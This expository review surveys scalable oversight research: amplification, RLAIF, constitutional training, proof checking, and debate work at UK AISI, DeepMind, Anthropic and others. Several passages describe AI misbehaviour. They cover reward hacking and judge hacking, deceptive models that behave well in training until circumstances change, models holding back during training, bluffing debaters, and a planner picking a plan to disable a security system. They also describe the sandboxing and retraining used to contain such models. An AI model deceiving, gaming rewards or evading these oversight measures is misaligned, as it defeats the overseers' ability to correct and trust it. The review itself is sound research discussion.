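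Deep Cogito calls its method an alignment strategy, but the only evidence it published is benchmark scores that measure ability. Those scores compare finished models from different developers, so they do not show how much the loop of amplification and distillation contributed. By November 2025, the company's description no longer used the method's name. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) says only that the models learn through process supervision, meaning feedback on the steps of reasoning. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, instead describes self-play with reinforcement learning in its listing, *Cogito v2.1 671B*.

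### When a model's verdict is the reward

RLAIF comes closer to the situation envisioned in 2018, because it can train a model on tasks that have no answer key. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the common sources of reward for reasoning models. DeepSeek used RLAIF to make R1 more helpful in ordinary conversation, where training on checkable answers had helped little.

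DeepSeek's researchers had an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, compare two responses to each request. They ran each comparison four times, shuffling the order to cancel out any preference for the first or second position, and averaged the scores. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses. They then trained a reward model on 66,000 such pairs.

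Asking DeepSeek-V3 four times and averaging its verdicts is a very small amplification step. It reduces random error, but the verdicts share biases, and the method doesn't split the question into parts that are easier to judge. R1's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a model compares responses, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the last stage of training. DeepSeek-V3 had made its comparisons using that benchmark's prompt format, so some of the gain may come from learning to write responses that such a judge rates highly.

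DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more training on it could lead to reward hacking. For reasoning tasks, it used no learned reward models. Kenton and colleagues later tried debate as a remedy for reward hacking.

The verdicts reflect the judgment of many people, none of whom judged these responses. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on web pages and books, then trained it further as a chat model. DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek-V3 may have picked up some of the preferences it applies as a judge from those models. The human predictor H' of 2018 would also have been a model, but it was supposed to predict the decisions of a particular person, who could be asked whether its predictions were right.

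Constitution-based training, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, makes part of this judgment explicit. People write down principles, and a model uses them to revise or compare responses. Readers can see and dispute these principles, which they cannot do with preferences a model absorbs from web pages. But the principles are general, and the model decides what they require in each case. In amplification, H was supposed to make these value judgments while combining the answers to a particular question. With a constitution, the goal still comes from people, but they do not get the help in applying it that amplification was meant to give them.

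### What a proof checker replaces

Formal proof checking solves the supervision problem for mathematical correctness without relying on a person's judgment or a model's. A program can accept or reject a proof written in Lean, however long it is, so nobody has to understand the argument to know that it is valid.

A proof checker also provides a stronger test than comparing final answers, because it examines every step and works equally well on open problems. R1-Zero could be rewarded for reaching a correct number by faulty reasoning, and it needed questions whose answers someone already knew. Proofs are awkward to train on without a checker. *O1 Replication Journey* describes removing all proof problems from its data and keeping problems with numerical answers.

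Zelikman and colleagues listed the conditions behind an earlier success with Lean. Researchers had to translate the problems into Lean, check proofs directly and sample many attempts at each problem. They also needed a separate model to estimate how promising an attempt was, and a starting model that already knew a lot of mathematics. Zelikman and colleagues noted that many domains do not meet all of these conditions. Better models make some of them easier to meet, but checking validity directly requires a precise definition of success.

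A checker cannot verify whether that statement is what people meant. If someone mistakenly states a theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd, any conclusion about them has a valid proof, because no such numbers exist. A checker also does not test whether a theorem is interesting or whether a proof helps anyone understand it. Likewise, a program can be proved to meet a specification that leaves out something its users need. To choose between two transit systems this way, people would have to specify in advance how to weigh every cost against every delay, and the purpose of amplification was to help them work that out.

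## What the proposers, laboratories and critics say

Experiments can show whether a method works, but rarely why researchers gave it up or came back to it. The evidence for that is what researchers say about their own work and where organizations put people and money. This evidence can help explain intentions and priorities, but it cannot settle whether a method works, since organizations sometimes fund ideas that fail and drop ideas that would have succeeded.

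### Christiano's reasons for moving on

In 2021, a reader asked online whether anyone was still pursuing iterated amplification. Christiano replied that it was a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but that he called it a research direction rather than an algorithm because nobody had fully worked it out. He also described two limits on what it could do.

One problem concerns what Christiano called inaccessible information, which a model has learned but people cannot draw out by splitting questions into subquestions. Suppose a person who speaks only English has to supervise a model's translations from a language it learned from millions of sentences. The model may have learned what a phrase means, but the person's subquestions cannot establish the meaning unless the person and copies of the model repeat the learning. They could in principle summarize the patterns in each half of the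 sentences and then combine the summaries. But the summaries would be too large for the model to memorize, and it could not work them out again for every question.

The other limit is the size of the tree of subquestions. After Barnes's work on obfuscated arguments, Christiano thought the models' own abilities limited how large a tree they could use, though he still thought the tree could be far larger than the human supervisor could handle.

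These problems led him to imitative generalization, a method in which people learn from data with a machine's help. The machine searches for a body of background knowledge z, which for translation might be a grammar and dictionary written in English. It looks for the z that maximizes

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z).

P_H(z) is how plausible people find z before they see the data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability that people relying on z would assign to the known answer y for an example x, and the sum covers all the examples. People then use the best z to answer new questions. In the translation example, English speakers could check a new sentence against the dictionary. A realistic z would be too long for anyone to read, so people would need something like amplification or debate to consult it. Christiano saw the new method as continuous with amplification and based on very similar assumptions,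 but said it clearly didn't handle every possible case.

In another exchange from about the same time, Christiano recalled that until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He therefore already had serious doubts when his paper with Shlegeris and Amodei came out that October. He had paused his theoretical work to help get applied research started, and he denied that he returned to theory because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready.

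When Christiano explained his reasons, he pointed to Barnes's work and to problems that he thought should have been obvious in advance. He didn't mention Ought, although the more common account is that amplification failed when Ought's experiments did. The person who asked *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* had heard that Ought's attempts at factored cognition had failed and had made many people pessimistic, but doubted that this counted against amplification itself.

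Christiano also had a strict standard for failure. His approach was to propose a training strategy, look for any plausible situation in which it would lead to catastrophe, and then look for a strategy that covered that situation too. A method can fail this test and still work in practice. For example, he thought that recursive reward modeling, in which people can judge an agent's actions by their results, might break down only long after AI had transformed the world, but he was not comfortable relying on that. According to Christiano, Irving had never been as worried about amplification's problems, partly because Irving wanted a method that was good enough in practice.

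Christiano's account shows that he, the main proposer of amplification, gave up on it for theoretical reasons when nobody had tried the full loop with people and capable language models. It is a recollection by someone with a stake in the idea, and it doesn't show that amplification would have worked.

### Ought and the Superalignment team

Ought moved from experiments to building Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts information from them. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. Ought kept working on decomposition for a time. Reppert and colleagues split questions about placebos in medical trials into small steps, and these are the kind of questions a research assistant typically has to answer. But users can usually check the assistant's answers against the papers, so a successful product would not show that people can supervise work they cannot check.

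OpenAI made a much larger commitment in July 2023, when it created the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI warned in the announcement, quoted in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and then have it do much of the remaining work. People would need help evaluating that work, so scalable oversight was part of the plan from the start.

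OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power, according to a Lawfare commentary. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and five people familiar with its work backed up his account to Fortune (2024). OpenAI dissolved the team that month. By August, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024). They had led the papers on weak-to-strong generalization, prover-verifier games and book summaries, respectively.

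Leike complained about resources and priorities, so the end of the team is not evidence against the methods it studied, though it dispersed the people who knew those methods best. OpenAI still says that it devotes much of its alignment effort to methods that can keep working as models become more capable. It has also given $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute.

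### Who works on debate now

That institute, UK AISI, published a research agenda for its alignment team in 2025. The team sketches a safety case for a promising method, looks for holes in it, and tries to turn each one into a well-defined problem for specialists in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science. It chose debate for one of its first sketches and aimed to expand debate research dramatically. The agenda treats debate as a way to train models, as the 2018 proposal did. UK AISI also invites research on the human judges, such as whether training should give more weight to verdicts they feel confident about.

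In 2026, several of the people behind this agenda left to found Resolution, a nonprofit that launched as Sequent. They include Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, and Jacob Pfau, a lead author on the safety case sketch. Irving told 80,000 Hours in June that he had left for family reasons, so his departure does not imply a judgment on the institute's program.

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders list amplification and debate under scalable oversight, alongside learning theory, game theory and other fields, and hope these fields will fill gaps in one another. For instance, learning theory might help predict which equilibrium a debate will reach in training. The founders call debate "useless" if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria. Coefficient Giving, a funder, has since granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends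 on hiring and computing needs. The grant is several times the size of the £30 million Alignment Project, though Resolution has not said how much of it will go to debate.

Google DeepMind calls its program amplified oversight, which it defined as being able to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described a more specific aim, to let weak overseers give strong systems good incentives during training. They reported that most of the amplified oversight team's effort was going into debate experiments it had not yet published. The paper by Kenton and colleagues appeared the following month.

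The program is broader than its name suggests. In one study, DeepMind's researchers gave people AI help with fact-checking. Showing them evidence helped a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make people trust it too much and lower their overall accuracy. Another method, MONA, changes how the agent is trained rather than improving the overseer's judgment. The agent learns to maximize only the immediate reward for each step, which the overseer sets by considering where the step is likely to lead. The agent therefore gains nothing from a trick that would bring reward only several steps later, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

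Shah and Farquhar also describe a general shift towards work that Google can use in its current models. They mention monitoring systems and misuse detectors that are already in use, but give no such example for debate. So DeepMind is investing seriously in debate as research, but there is no public sign that it trains its products with debate.

Anthropic trained debaters in 2023, but a major line of its published work in 2026 follows the Superalignment plan of automating alignment research. Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had found ways to reduce deception, flattery and other failures in language models. The agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The study isn't about debate, but that doesn't prove Anthropic has dropped debate, since DeepMind's debate experiments went unpublished for some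 time.

Smaller groups do much of the remaining work. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael, whose group at New York University trained debaters by self-play, describes debate research as a search for methods that make judges more accurate as debaters get stronger. Wells and colleagues hope to use debate to train AI systems that do alignment research, because the alignment of later models will depend on whether those systems are honest. Arcadia Alignment, which set up a scalable oversight team in 2026, fears that on questions whose answers are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate.

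### Continuity or a shared problem

Wells and colleagues have the impression that many safety researchers know the idea of AI debate but do not realize that the 2018 proposal was about training. If they are right, many readers will have taken experiments with prompted models as tests of the proposal itself. Some researchers see the recent work as a return to the original idea because, in both DeepMind's experiments and those of Wells and colleagues, a model learns from winning and losing debates, and the purpose is to improve the opening answer.

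Irving sees a wider gap between the original idea and current work. In a March 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, he said that the original paper imagined debates with perhaps dozens of rounds, and that current experiments have a couple of rounds and are "nothing like that". He would not expect current experiments to have all the properties of the full scheme. Human experts can argue for hours, but Irving told 80,000 Hours that models lose accuracy after a few exchanges. He expects superintelligent models to manage much longer debates, so today's results may not carry over.

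Irving also regrets that little happened for years after Barnes's experiments at OpenAI. He said that he had failed to get similar work started at DeepMind. He did not say that researchers had tested debate in those years and rejected it.

The case for continuity is weaker for amplification. Christiano considers imitative generalization its successor, but neither he nor the companies that train models on their own reasoning claim to have carried out the 2018 plan with a person in the role of H. Irving, however, describes debate as a modification of amplification, and on that view any continued use of debate preserves part of amplification.

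People also use the term "scalable oversight" for a much wider group of methods. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all plan to combine character training, some form of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. He counts constitution-based training as scalable oversight, along with amplification and debate, because all three use models to help supervise models. The three methods address the same supervision problem and face some of the same obstacles, but constitution-based training has neither the opponent used in debate nor the tree of subquestions used in amplification.

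Others have lost confidence in the ideas behind amplification. In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, the author had come to find two of them less compelling: that imitating people would avoid many disasters, and that splitting up complex tasks would improve human oversight. The first seemed less compelling because the line between imitation and reinforcement learning had turned out to be blurry. The model that Wu and colleagues trained to summarize books, for example, first imitated people and then learned from rewards.

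### Whether judging answers can reach hidden goals

Some critics doubted from the start that better supervision would solve the main problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that Christiano's answers to one difficulty seemed to make others worse. Yudkowsky could see no version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI thought that such proposals merely obscured the core difficulty of alignment, while Christiano was not convinced that a deep core difficulty existed.

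One worry is that a model could have its own goal and give good answers in training only because doing so helps it later. Even a judge who evaluated every answer perfectly would reward that model. Christiano accepted this point in December 2022, in a written discussion published by Conjecture, an AI company working on alignment. He said supervision could fail in two main ways. People's evaluations might not be good enough, or training might produce a deceptive model that behaves well until its circumstances change. Using AI to help with supervision addresses only the first problem.

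UK AISI answers by limiting where the system works and by never ending its training. In its example, a company uses the system only for its own AI research. One copy answers questions and cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a report. The company then resets the data centre. It uses debates to evaluate every answer and action, and regularly retrains the models on the results. A model that starts misbehaving after its initial training therefore still loses reward, and the company can tolerate a few bad actions because a small number could not cause a disaster.

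The report itself gets a stricter check, and the company uses it only if it passes several debates in a row. As with a panel of judges, repeating the debate helps only to the extent that the errors are independent.

This plan also relies on the safety case's premise about exploration, that the model does not hold back during training. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not hiding a weakness from him. UK AISI says it does not yet know how to get robust guarantees of this kind and expects to need new methods for examining the model's internals. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that debate or amplification alone could not give high confidence. The reply therefore answers the objection only for low-stakes uses, and only if this technical problem is solved. It would not cover a system that could cause a catastrophe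 with a single betrayal.

### Whether persuasion leads to truth

A debater earns its reward by convincing the judge, so critics expect training to make models persuasive whether or not they are truthful. Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Irving himself compares a weak judge to a weak opponent in Go. A program trained long enough against one fixed, weak player learns moves that beat that player but becomes bad at Go.

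The standard reply is that debate, unlike training on a judge's approval alone, rewards an opponent for exposing attempts to trick the judge. DeepMind's experiment supports this reply, since the opponent slowed judge hacking, although it also learned to bluff. Earlier evidence is less convincing than it looks. Irving pointed out that in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, honest debaters kept winning even when quotations from the hidden story were not verified, so a liar could have invented them. He concluded that the models must have been poor at inventing plausible lies, inclined to tell the truth, or prone to giving themselves away. None of these would protect a judge from a more capable and less honest model.

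Wells and colleagues suggest using the strongest available model as the judge instead of a deliberately weak one. Developers could train it to match human verdicts on the small questions that settle a debate. This would remove many easy tricks, but developers could be confident in the results only on tasks where people can judge those small questions correctly. On other tasks, they would have to hope the judge's skill generalized.

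### Whether human judgment is too weak

A longer debate does not help if people are wrong about the question it ends on. Irving expects supervision to become harder, perhaps suddenly, once models pass human ability. He once wrote a program to play a board game and kept beating it as he increased the number of moves it looked ahead. When he added a couple more, it beat him every time, because it could look ahead past his tactics.

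In a comment on UK AISI's agenda, a researcher at the institute proposed designing debates for judges who make mistakes. The protocol would assume that people are wrong about some fraction ε of the questions, without knowing which ones, and would report uncertainty if that many errors could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and people may misjudge up to nine papers. If they count 66 supporting papers, at least 57 really do, so the verdict stands. If they count 52, the true number could be as low as 43, so the protocol would report uncertainty.

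This assumption is weaker than assuming that people make only random errors, but it is still a big one. If people are wrong about most questions in some field, the protocol would either constantly report uncertainty or, if its designers had set ε too low, give wrong answers with confidence.

Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture raised a related objection in his 2022 discussion with Christiano. Alfour argued that an AI system may eventually propose complicated and dangerous plans unlike anything in its training, and that the AI helping people evaluate those plans might not keep up. Christiano asked why the planner's abilities would carry over to the new situation when the evaluator's would not. In his design, the two are parts of the same model and see the same data, so whatever the planner learns should also be available to the evaluator.

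But Christiano told Alfour that his research now focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands the consequences of a plan and the evaluator does not use that understanding. For instance, a planner might choose a plan because it would disable a security system, while the evaluator, when asked whether the plan is safe, answers as a person who had missed this would.
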